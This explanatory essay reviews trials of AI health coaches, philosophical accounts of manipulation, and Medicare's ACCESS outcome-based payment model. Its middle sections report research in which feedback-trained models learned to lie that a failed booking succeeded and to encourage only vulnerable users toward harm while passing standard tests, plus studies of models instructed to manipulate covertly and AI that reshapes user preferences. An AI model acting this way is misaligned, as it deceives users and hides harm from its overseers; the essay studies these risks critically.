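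The whole package seems to have improved health, but the trial can't show how much the AI contributed. People can learn from a glucose monitor alone which meals raise their blood sugar, and the coaches and clinicians may account for much of the remaining improvement. To measure the software's effect, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same devices, coaches and medical supervision, but with generic dietary advice.

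The first author, Kevin Pantalone, is an endocrinologist at Cleveland Clinic. The hospital's article doesn't list a funder or indicate whether any of the researchers had ties to Twin Health. It also doesn't explain the 2.4%. One success among the 50 people in usual care would be 2.0%, and one among the 48 who finished would be 2.1%, so the researchers must have excluded some people or estimated missing results.

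### Chatbots that give advice

Trials of language models as coaches have so far mostly found that people like them, not that they coach better than systems that choose from a list of messages. They ought to coach better, because they can hold a conversation.

Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, added a language model to a chatbot that commented on people's food diaries. In a seven-week trial with 81 people, one group used the original chatbot, which followed fixed rules. A second group used the same chatbot with its messages reworded by the model, and a third got the reworded messages plus counselling from the model about problems such as eating under stress. In a separate test before the trial, people preferred about 65% of the reworded messages to the originals.

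The language model did not consistently improve diet, mood or use of the chatbot. Of 18 comparisons between groups for calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, about what we would expect from chance. The counselling group used the chatbot on more days than the group with the original version, but the chatbot prompted them every Friday to try the counselling. The trial was small and relied on participants to record their own meals. Every group had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the original version helped. The language model was modest even for 2024, so a stronger one might do better.

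*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) reports a 30-day trial that combined a bandit with a language model. The bandit chose one of four types of message, such as a comparison with other people or a reminder of the benefits of exercise, and the language model wrote the text. The 54 active participants rated the model's personalized messages well above messages without personalization. Changes in their motivation to exercise were small and uncertain.

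*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial of whether people act on a chatbot's advice and feel better as a result. The trial, run mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked 2,302 people in the UK to talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

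Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies and received tips on those. People followed advice slightly more often when the model had their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6%). More than 60% followed advice even when it had serious consequences.

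Their well-being was no better than the control group's. Right after the conversation it was slightly worse, by 0.09 points on a combined score, perhaps because talking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about gardening. At the follow-up it was 0.02 points lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the control group, where the pattern was if anything stronger. A company that looked only at its own users would miss this and could present their improvement as proof that its advice works. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The same kind of selection made joiners look cheaper in Illinois.

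The trial relied on self-reported behaviour. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation might have helped equally. People also followed advice more often after conversations with more flattery. This result was exploratory, but it suggests that an optimizer rewarded when people follow its advice might learn to flatter them, which could become manipulative.

Two trials from 2026 also rely on what users report. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app with students, who used it on about 3.5 days a week. Loneliness and the sense of belonging showed statistically significant but tiny improvements (standardized effects of 0.03 and 0.04). In October, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reported on chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The researchers offered them to 5,960 adults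 in Google's health app. Users of the specially designed versions were more likely to say they felt prepared than users of a basic chatbot. The researchers asked them right after the conversation, before they had seen the doctor.

### Better metrics and better health

How much each trial can tell a payer depends on its comparison group as well as its outcome.

| Trial | Comparison group | Difference from that group |
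|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | No messages, or random ones | More recorded steps, clearest in the first month |
| *Bloom* | Activity planning without the AI coach | No clear difference in steps |
| Mathioudakis and colleagues | Human-led programme | Similar clinical results, more completions |
| Cleveland Clinic | Usual care | Lower blood sugar and weight from the whole package |
| Li and colleagues | Chatbot with fixed rules | No consistent difference in logged diet |
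| Luettgau and colleagues | Chat about hobbies | More advice reportedly followed, similar well-being |

Google's trial is the best evidence that an algorithm can learn to raise a logged metric, but it did not measure health. Only the Twin Health trial found that participants had better health than people without a programme, and the AI was just one part of what participants received. The diabetes prevention trial compared AI only with a programme run by human coaches. That comparison helps an employer who already pays for human coaches decide whether to switch, but it is less useful to one deciding whether to pay for any coaching.

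In *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of chatbots for diabetes, heart disease and related conditions. Half were technical evaluations, such as tests with simulated output. Users generally found the chatbots helpful, but few studies measured behaviour or physical health, and those that did were usually short or very small. *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, a 2026 review, found the most consistent benefits in short-term behaviour.

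*The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness* describes a planned trial of a language-model coach made by Oura, which sells a ring that tracks sleep and activity. The coach will encourage two to three hours of moderate exercise a week, and the other groups in the trial won't have access to it. The researchers will measure a physical outcome, the stiffness of people's arteries, which wearing the ring for longer can't improve.

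## When influence becomes manipulation

A physical measurement such as arterial stiffness can show that an AI coach made people healthier, but not how the coach got them to exercise. Suppose a walking app messages Priya on a wet evening to say that her friend Tom has been following her progress and will be disappointed if she stops now. Tom never said this and doesn't know the app exists. Priya feels guilty and goes for a walk. After a year of similar messages, her blood pressure has fallen.

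The company could test this coach rigorously by sending messages about disappointed friends to 1,000 people chosen at random and none to another 1,000, then having nurses take everyone's blood pressure. If the first group walked 800 more steps a day and had lower readings, the messages caused the difference. But if a rival company ran the same trial with a coach that only makes true statements and got exactly the same results, no one could tell from the figures that one of the coaches lied to its users every week.

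A trial can't show whether the company was entitled to send the messages, however many people take part. Lower blood pressure also doesn't show that the change was good for Priya overall, since she might have had better uses for those evenings.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) takes three proposals from the philosopher Robert Noggle: that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, that it pressures them without coercing them, and that it tricks them.

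Priya's case doesn't fit well with the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. She cares about Tom and believes that he will be disappointed, so she concludes that she should walk. Her reasoning is fine, but it starts from a lie. Susser and colleagues give a similar example of someone who gets their partner to clean the house by pretending that a mother is coming to visit. Even if guilt moved Priya rather than reasoning, guilt would have been a sensible response if Tom really did mind. The pressure account fits slightly better, because the message attaches a social penalty to staying at home. But a true message from Tom would put just as much pressure on her.

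Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that deliberately exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, without the person noticing or being able to discover it easily. Deception is one form of it. Priya knows the app wants her to walk, but she doesn't know that it made up the reason. If Tom had really asked about her progress and the app had passed this on, she could weigh his question and perhaps decide that he was being unreasonable. Even then, some people would be uneasy. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics that someone might try after reasons have failed, and one of them is warning a person that their friends will think less of them.

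Under Noggle's own definition, roughly, people manipulate someone when they deliberately give that person beliefs, desires or feelings that they, the influencers, consider faulty. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this definition "influencer-centered" because it depends on the influencer's standards. A programmer who writes the message about Tom knows that Priya has nothing to feel guilty about, so the programmer is manipulating her.

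Both definitions require an intention, which is a problem when the influence comes from an optimizer. If a language model writes hundreds of messages and a bandit algorithm keeps sending whichever kind raises step counts, it might settle on messages about invented friends without anyone having decided to deceive Priya. The company would have been careless, but carelessness isn't manipulation under either definition.

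An account based on covert incentives avoids this difficulty. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective that is hidden from them. The objective can come from the system's training, even if nobody wrote it as an instruction. On this account, Priya's coach is manipulative only if she doesn't know what it is for. If the app openly states its purpose of raising her step count, its method is hidden but its objective is not. The account works better for a coach that recommends long walks because a shoe company secretly pays it to.

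*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) points out that some laws and codes instead define manipulation mainly by its harmful results. By that standard, the lie about Tom is manipulation only if it damages something else Priya values, such as the friendship.

The table applies three of these accounts to four coaches.

| What the coach does | Is the influence hidden? | Is the objective hidden? | Does the user end up worse off? |
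|---|---|---|---|
| Invents Tom's disappointment, and Priya gets healthier | Yes | No, if the app admits it wants more steps | No |
| Passes on Tom's real disappointment | No | No | No |
| Gives true reasons for long walks, but a shoe company secretly pays it | Partly | Yes | Probably not |
| Recommends running and explains the risks, and Priya injures her knee | No | No | Yes |

The hidden-influence account best matches most people's reaction to the invented friend. For software, it seems sensible to drop the requirement that somebody intended the deception, because the message misleads Priya in the same way whether a programmer wrote it or an algorithm learned to send it.

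### Harm from the method and harm from the result

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can hurt people. Process harm occurs when the influence undermines a person's ability to reason and decide, whatever happens afterwards. Outcome harm occurs when the person then believes or does something that is bad for them. The coach that invents Tom's disappointment causes process harm even though the outcome is healthy. Priya suffers only outcome harm when she hurts her knee after the other coach honestly recommends running.

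A manipulative method can still be justified. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria probably manipulates its customers if it puts healthy food at eye level so that they take it without thinking, but they accept that a large enough benefit could outweigh the harm. For the message about Tom, the relevant benefit is the gain over an honest message. If the lie adds 800 steps a day and a truthful reminder would have added 700, the lie's benefit is only 100 steps. If Priya finds out about the lie, she may also ignore the app when it correctly tells her to see a doctor, and the trial might not last long enough to detect this.

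How much process harm a single lie does is debatable. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation threatens autonomy, meaning a person's ability to run their own life. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, objects that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology actually reduces autonomy. Priya may have fallen for one invented message and still be in charge of her life, but a coach that decides every evening what she will feel guilty about is more worrying.

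### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026 Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reported an attempt to measure both kinds of harm. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the health experiments, they chose a concern such as poor sleep and compared two invented supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other. Chance then put each person in one of three groups:

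- The control group read cards that favoured one side.
- A second group chatted with the model, which had a covert goal of promoting one side but also had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts.
- A third group chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards everyone gave their view again, and the researchers offered them ways to act on it. In the health experiments, participants could give up part of their bonus payment for a trial of their chosen supplement.

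The percentages below come from the researchers' counts. The last column compares the model that had instructions to manipulate with the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with covert goal | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Health: strengthened existing view | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
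| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Finance: strengthened existing view | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Finance: invested money | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Policy: strengthened existing view | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
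| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |

An odds ratio divides the odds of a result in one group by the odds in another. Among people in the health experiments who talked to the manipulative model, about 55 switched for every 45 who didn't, which gives odds of 1.23. With the cards, the odds were 0.86. Dividing 1.23 by 0.86 gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.42.

The model's effects were weakest in health. When instructed to manipulate people, it got more of them to switch supplements than the cards did, but it didn't detectably change how many paid for one or asked to consult a health adviser. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.58 to 0.93).

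These results don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health. The control group also got one-sided information, so the experiments measured only what the model added to it. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. A model with fewer restrictions might do better. People in India were more likely than those in the UK and US to commit to action on health, even though fewer of them strengthened their views, so results from one country may not apply in another.

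For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't cause any real harm, and the supplements and funds didn't exist. The outcomes show only that people changed their minds or acted, and some of them may have responded to good arguments.

To measure process harm, the researchers had another language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a covert goal. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in their influence on any of the four policy outcomes.

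People were less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. This doesn't prove that appeals to guilt fail, because the researchers didn't assign the cues at random, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting.

The health results also complicate the finding. In the health conversations, 55% of people switched sides after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% for the model given only a covert goal, a significant difference. But the researchers didn't count cues in these conversations, so we can't tell which tactics, if any, were responsible.

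Counting cues is difficult. The judging model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but 57% on a harder set. On a small sample of hard cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Manipulate*, report the opposite pattern among 120 people, with stronger manipulation producing larger effects, but their study is much weaker evidence than the DeepMind study. Their main outcome is an index they created that combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, and they give two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what seems to be the same relationship.

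### Advice that changes decisions but not ratings

A payer may not be able to judge influence well by counting manipulative cues, and a September 2026 experiment suggests that asking users whether they trust the coach wouldn't work well either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 US investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers chose companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order and removed their names. Participants then discussed their ranking with an AI and ranked the companies again.

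The software assigned the AI a ranking in advance, without regard to the merits, and the AI presented it as its own judgement. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to personal details such as their job, age, income and values. It might tell someone who valued security that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Separately, the AI matched its style of speech to the personality of half of the participants. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same throughout.

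Matching people's style made no reliable difference. When the AI connected its arguments to people's lives, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). But people's stated likelihood of investing in the AI's favourite stock rose by similar amounts, 17.5 points on a 100-point scale with the personal arguments and 16.0 without them.

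Participants who got the personal arguments rated the AI about the same as the others did on seven measures, including trust, intelligence and whether its advice was right. An analysis the researchers added afterwards rules out all but fairly small differences on six of the measures. Likeability, the seventh, was slightly lower with personal arguments, but chance could explain that.

Participants partly noticed the AI's influence, but noticing it didn't protect them. On a seven-point scale of how much the AI had influenced them, their average rating was 5.20 with personal arguments and 4.46 without. They had no way to discover that the AI's ranking was arbitrary. An AI health coach could use the same technique by linking every suggestion to a user's grandchildren. If it began to recommend whatever its owner wanted to sell, satisfaction scores might not change.

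### How training on approval can reward manipulation

Satisfaction scores become more dangerous when a developer also trains the model on them. Many chatbots let people mark a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers can use these ratings as a reward, which makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply people approved of. If users approve of flattery or comforting lies, training will make those more likely too.

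*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small language models and simulated users. The researchers let a model talk to the users, trained it on the users' approval, and repeated this several times. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and the model learned to encourage those who would approve of it.

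It learned this even when only 2% of users in these therapy-like conversations were open to such influence, and it still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. To see why, suppose that 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. The other two approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Expected approvals from 100 users |
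|---|---|
| Always gives honest advice | 79.0 |
| Always encourages | 21.4 |
| Encourages only the two vulnerable users | 80.2 |

Training for approval favours the third row, although the gain is tiny. The behaviour is also hard to spot. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding standard safety training did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the trained model learned to talk people out of travelling instead. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different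 from before the training.

Language models simulated the users in these experiments, and the models under test were small even for 2024. The researchers also chose situations where they expected problems. The results show that approval can teach a model to manipulate, but they don't measure how often this happens in products. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' study with human raters, in which training on feedback led models to mislead people about facts and computer code.

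### When a system changes what people want

If the coach has changed what users want, a company cannot cite their satisfaction a year later as proof that the coach helped them, even if they report it honestly.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It therefore learns to soothe her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

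The mathematics is simple. Carroll and colleagues represent a person's state of mind at each moment as θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the value that she would then give to an action as a reward R. A system that maximizes satisfaction as people feel it at the time adds these up:

total = R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

Here a₀ is the system's first action, θ₀ is the person's state of mind at that point, and so on. The actions can change θ as well as the reward. In another of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him a conspiracy theory at every one of T steps gives:

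total = −100 + 100 × (T − 1)

This is zero after two steps and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he didn't want this at the start. Similarly, a fitness app could turn someone who resents daily targets into someone who can't bear to miss one and who then gives the app an excellent review.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count. The table describes them as they would apply to Alice.

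| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Hers at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she finally approves |
| Hers at the start | The AI may hold her to wishes that she has good reason to drop |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her to better preferences than these |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
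| Hers right now, ignoring the future | The AI overlooks later costs, as with clickbait |
| One set that the designers think is correct | The designers have to decide what Alice should want |
| All that she might come to have, each of which must prefer the AI's help to none | The AI may again be able to do almost nothing |

An AI that relies on a person's starting preferences may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI serving this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then finds that he hates life as a poet.

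### The objection that education does the same

Teachers also change what people want. A pupil who is bored by music may come to love it, and nobody thinks the teacher has wronged her because she once would have preferred to play football. Therapy and advice from friends can change preferences too. The objection is that if changing preferences is suspect, so is most of what we value in other people's influence.

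One reply is that the method matters. A pupil usually knows that someone is trying to teach her, and she can ask for reasons and disagree. Susser and colleagues draw a similar line between nutrition labels, which help people think about their food, and cafeteria layouts, which work best when people don't think. By this standard, a coach that explains why walking helps the heart resembles a teacher, but the coach that invents Tom's disappointment doesn't, even if Priya ends up loving her walks.

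Carroll and colleagues offer a different test, shown in the last row of the table. They call influence "unambiguously desirable" if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every set of preferences she might come to have. Helping a smoker to quit can pass, because she wants to stop when she signs up and is glad afterwards. Soothing Alice fails, because her original self objects. An app that teaches people to enjoy exercise passes for someone who joined for that purpose, but perhaps not for someone whose employer enrolled her.

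This test is too strict to apply to all education, since many children would reject much useful schooling in advance. It also places no limits on method, so a lie could pass if Priya would accept it for the sake of her health both beforehand and afterward.

A formula probably can't determine whether influence is manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in the story about Bob also fit a story in which the influence looks beneficial. For example, he might hate his first few piano lessons and then love them. To tell the cases apart, we need to know how the system changed him and whether he had good reasons to change, and we can't learn either from his final satisfaction. This is also why anyone testing for informed endorsement has to tell people about the methods before asking for their approval.

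### What the EU AI Act forbids

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

Under that threshold, the ban probably doesn't cover Priya's coach, because the lie made her healthier. It could apply if she had a heart condition and guilt about Tom kept her walking through chest pain. She wouldn't have to be harmed first, because the ban also covers practices likely to cause such harm.

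A threshold of significant harm keeps the ban from covering every pushy advertisement or exaggerated compliment. But it also makes it hard for the ban to cover small losses, even when they affect many people. If a health app manipulated a million users into spending £5 each on a useless supplement, they would lose £5 million in total, yet hardly any of them could claim significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold in their experiments partly for this reason.

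## Contracts that pay for health outcomes

Laws like the AI Act limit how a coach may influence people. A payer can also change what the coach's owner earns money for. On 5 July 2026, Medicare began testing this idea nationally through a ten-year program called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). It pays companies for helping people manage chronic conditions with technology, often including AI. A company gets its full fee only if enough of its patients reach targets such as lower blood pressure.

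The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, designed the ACCESS test. In *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, Sutton and Shiff (2025), two of the officials responsible, argue that paying for specific activities can limit innovation and increase costs. Under ACCESS, a company can use video calls with a nurse, an app or an AI agent, depending on what works.

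### Who can enrol

ACCESS is open to people in Original Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, but not to those in Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. The first four tracks cover early risks to the heart and kidneys, established diabetes and heart or kidney disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety. To join the early-risk track, a person needs high blood pressure or at least two of three other conditions: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes.

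Patients can sign up with a company themselves or through a doctor's referral, and they can leave after 90 days. The main rules, in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, exclude some very ill people, including those with severe heart failure, advanced kidney disease or moderate to severe dementia, from the two heart and kidney tracks. A company can propose further exclusions, but CMS has to approve them, and the company can't refuse everyone with a particular condition.

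Some people have high blood pressure readings only in a doctor's surgery, because being there makes them nervous. CMS lets a company enrol someone who says they have high blood pressure and check it later at home. The person has to leave if the home readings are normal, they take no blood pressure medicine and nothing else qualifies them. The company can keep up to two months of fees if it reports those readings, but if it hides them, CMS takes back everything it paid for that patient.

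### The starting measurement

The company has 60 days from enrolment to send CMS the patient's starting measurements. For blood pressure, it must use an approved upper-arm cuff that transmits readings automatically, and nobody may type in the numbers. Each figure it submits must be the average of at least three readings taken no more than 15 days earlier.

The rules are looser for other measures. Patients can report their own weight from a home scale. A cholesterol result can be up to a year old, even for someone with abnormal cholesterol. Suppose a woman's LDL cholesterol was 150 mg/dL eleven months ago, and her doctor has since lowered it to 115 with a statin. If the company submits the old result as her starting point and a result of 115 a year later, it gets credit for a fall of 35 mg/dL that happened before she enrolled.

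### What counts as success

Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which applies until the end of 2027, a patient must finish with a systolic blood pressure below 130 or at least 15 points below the starting figure. This is stricter than the 10-point fall that CMS's early documents gave as an example and news reports repeated. The table gives the targets for the early-risk track.

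| Measure | Who has to meet it | Success after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Everyone | Below 130, or down by at least 15 points |
| Weight | Everyone | Body mass index below 30 without gaining more than 5%, or weight down by at least 5% |
| HbA1c | People with prediabetes | Below 6.5% |
| LDL cholesterol | People with abnormal cholesterol | Below 100 mg/dL, or down by at least 30 mg/dL |

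The patient has to meet every target that applies. Someone with an independent 70% chance of meeting each of three targets would have a 34% chance of meeting them all. In the AI diabetes prevention trial, which used a different combined target, about 32% of participants succeeded with either kind of coach.

The other two tracks rely on questionnaires. For example, a patient with depression counts as a success if their score on a standard symptom scale falls by at least five points and they also meet any anxiety target. Blood pressure cuffs and lab tests cannot verify these answers, so a coach could improve its results by making patients feel they ought to report progress.

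### What Medicare pays

| Track | Maximum for the first year | Maximum for each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Early heart and kidney risks | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, heart or kidney disease | $420 | $210 |
| Muscle and joint pain | $180 | No later payment |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient pays the rest, unless the company waives the patient's share. Medicare pays separately for medicines and laboratory tests.

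CMS pays up to half of its share in monthly instalments and holds back the other half until the year is over. It then works out what proportion of the company's patients met all their targets. Until the end of 2027, a company needs 50% to earn the full fee. Below that, the formula is:

share of full fee = proportion of patients who succeeded ÷ 50%

This deduction cannot exceed half of the fee. A company with 1,000 patients in their first year on the early-risk track could receive up to $288,000 from Medicare, including $144,000 in instalments. If 400 patients succeed, it earns 80% of the total ($230,400). If 200 succeed, the formula gives 40%, but the limit on deductions raises this to 50%, so the company keeps its instalments and gets nothing more.

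The company would also keep the $144,000, half of its fee, if nobody succeeded, although CMS can remove companies with poor results. That half depends on enrolling people and continuing to look after them. The company earns $576 for each additional success between 250 and 500. Beyond 500 it earns nothing more, so it has little financial reason to help the patients who are still struggling. CMS plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients are, which gives the company some reason to continue.

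A second deduction discourages duplicate care. CMS reduces the fee if more than 10% of a company's patients start certain similar services with another provider, such as blood pressure monitoring. This deduction can't exceed 25%, and CMS applies only the larger of the two deductions.

### Missing data and dropouts

Patients count as failures if they leave by choice, stop responding, or have no final measurement. If 200 of the company's 1,000 patients drop out, it needs 500 successes among the other 800, or 62.5%, to earn the full fee. This is a much better measure than the usual vendor report, which covers only people still using the app.

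CMS leaves out patients who leave the company's service area or become ineligible during the year. That seems fair to the company, but some become ineligible because they are very ill, such as those who enter a hospice.

CMS cancels a patient's enrolment if the company doesn't send the first measurements within 60 days. A company might therefore also be able to drop unpromising patients by never submitting their measurements, unless CMS counts such patients as failures or investigates companies that lose many of them.

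### The first companies and the news since July

CMS accepted about 150 organizations before the launch. Most had never treated Medicare patients, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. Those accepted include the AI doctor start-up Doctronic, the device makers Withings and Whoop, and the nutrition service Berry Street (Fierce Healthcare, *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*).

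Several larger digital health companies did not join. Omada Health's president told Fierce Healthcare that the fees don't cover the cost of good care. Some participants think low fees are useful because they force companies to rely on software. Brandon Ballinger, co-founder of the heart health start-up Empirical Health, said that at these rates "you have to use software, not just headcount". The fees would make it hard to provide as much human help as Twin Health's patients received.

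In July, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, as the first participant in a linked pilot. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) reports that selected devices can go on sale without meeting some of the usual requirements while their makers collect data from Medicare patients. These data will be more useful for detecting malfunctions than for measuring benefit, unless they include similar patients without the device.

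In September, CMS announced four more tracks for spring 2027: heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), substance use disorders and quitting tobacco (Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). The successful smoking trials paid smokers directly, whereas a company that receives the money still has to use its staff or software to persuade people to stop smoking.

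By late November, CMS was sending letters about ACCESS to Medicare patients. NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026) urges independent pharmacies to take part and advertises that "just three patient engagements a year could earn you $100 per patient". CMS offers a similar payment to patients' own doctors, who can earn about $30 each time they review a company's update, up to roughly $100 a year. Doctors must write a note to be paid, but the patient's health doesn't have to improve, so ACCESS pays for some activity as well as for outcomes.

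Results are not yet available. The first patients will complete their year in July 2027, and companies then have 60 days to submit final measurements.

### What is better than paying for engagement

ACCESS makes half of the fee depend on measurements much closer to health than the enrolment or app use that other contracts pay for. High blood pressure contributes to strokes and heart attacks, and drugs that lower it prevent some of them, so a real 15-point fall is worth far more than a thousand extra app sessions. The company also has less opportunity to fake a transmitted cuff reading than to inflate a step count.

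CMS still compares each patient with a fixed target or with their own earlier measurements, rather than with a control group. It therefore credits the company with any improvement during the year, even if the patient's own doctor caused it by prescribing a stronger pill. In Cleveland Clinic's trial of Twin Health, people receiving usual care lost an average of 4.6% of their weight in a year, close to the 5% that ACCESS counts as success, so many of them must have lost more than 5% without the programme.

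### How much would improve anyway

Some patients will improve through regression to the mean alone, since a high blood pressure reading often comes from an unusually bad day. A simple formula gives the reading to expect next time:

expected second reading = mean + correlation × (first reading − mean)

The correlation measures how closely people's second readings follow their first. At 1, everyone keeps their position in the group, and at 0, the first reading doesn't help predict the second.

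As an illustration, assume that systolic readings in a group of patients average 135, with a standard deviation of 15, and that the correlation between two readings a year apart is 0.7. These are plausible round numbers, not figures from ACCESS. For someone whose first reading is 155:

expected second reading = 135 + 0.7 × (155 − 135) = 149

Without any treatment, we would expect readings that start at 155 to fall by an average of 6 points, to 149. Individual results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.7²), or about 10.7. If readings follow a bell curve, a company that did nothing would have met the 10-point target in CMS's early examples for about 35% of these patients. It would meet the stricter 15-point target for about 20%.

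Averaging several readings reduces it further, because good and bad days partly cancel out. If each figure is the average of readings from three separate days, and the daily variations are independent, the correlation rises:

new correlation = 3 × 0.7 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7) = 0.875

The standard deviation of the averages also falls, to about 13.4. The table shows both versions for the 155 example and for three starting points from CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026).

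| Starting figure | Needed after a year | Chance of success untreated, single readings | Chance of success untreated, three-day averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | Below 130 | 55% | 67% |
| 140 | Below 130 | 21% | 7% |
| 152 | 137 or lower | 18% | 2% |
| 155 | 140 or lower | 20% | 3% |

The three-reading rule could remove most of the problem for people who start high, but only if the readings come from different days. Three readings on one stressful morning are likely to all be high, so their average would be more like a single reading. CMS tells companies to follow clinical guidelines on how to take the readings, but its basic requirement doesn't specify that the three readings must come from different days.

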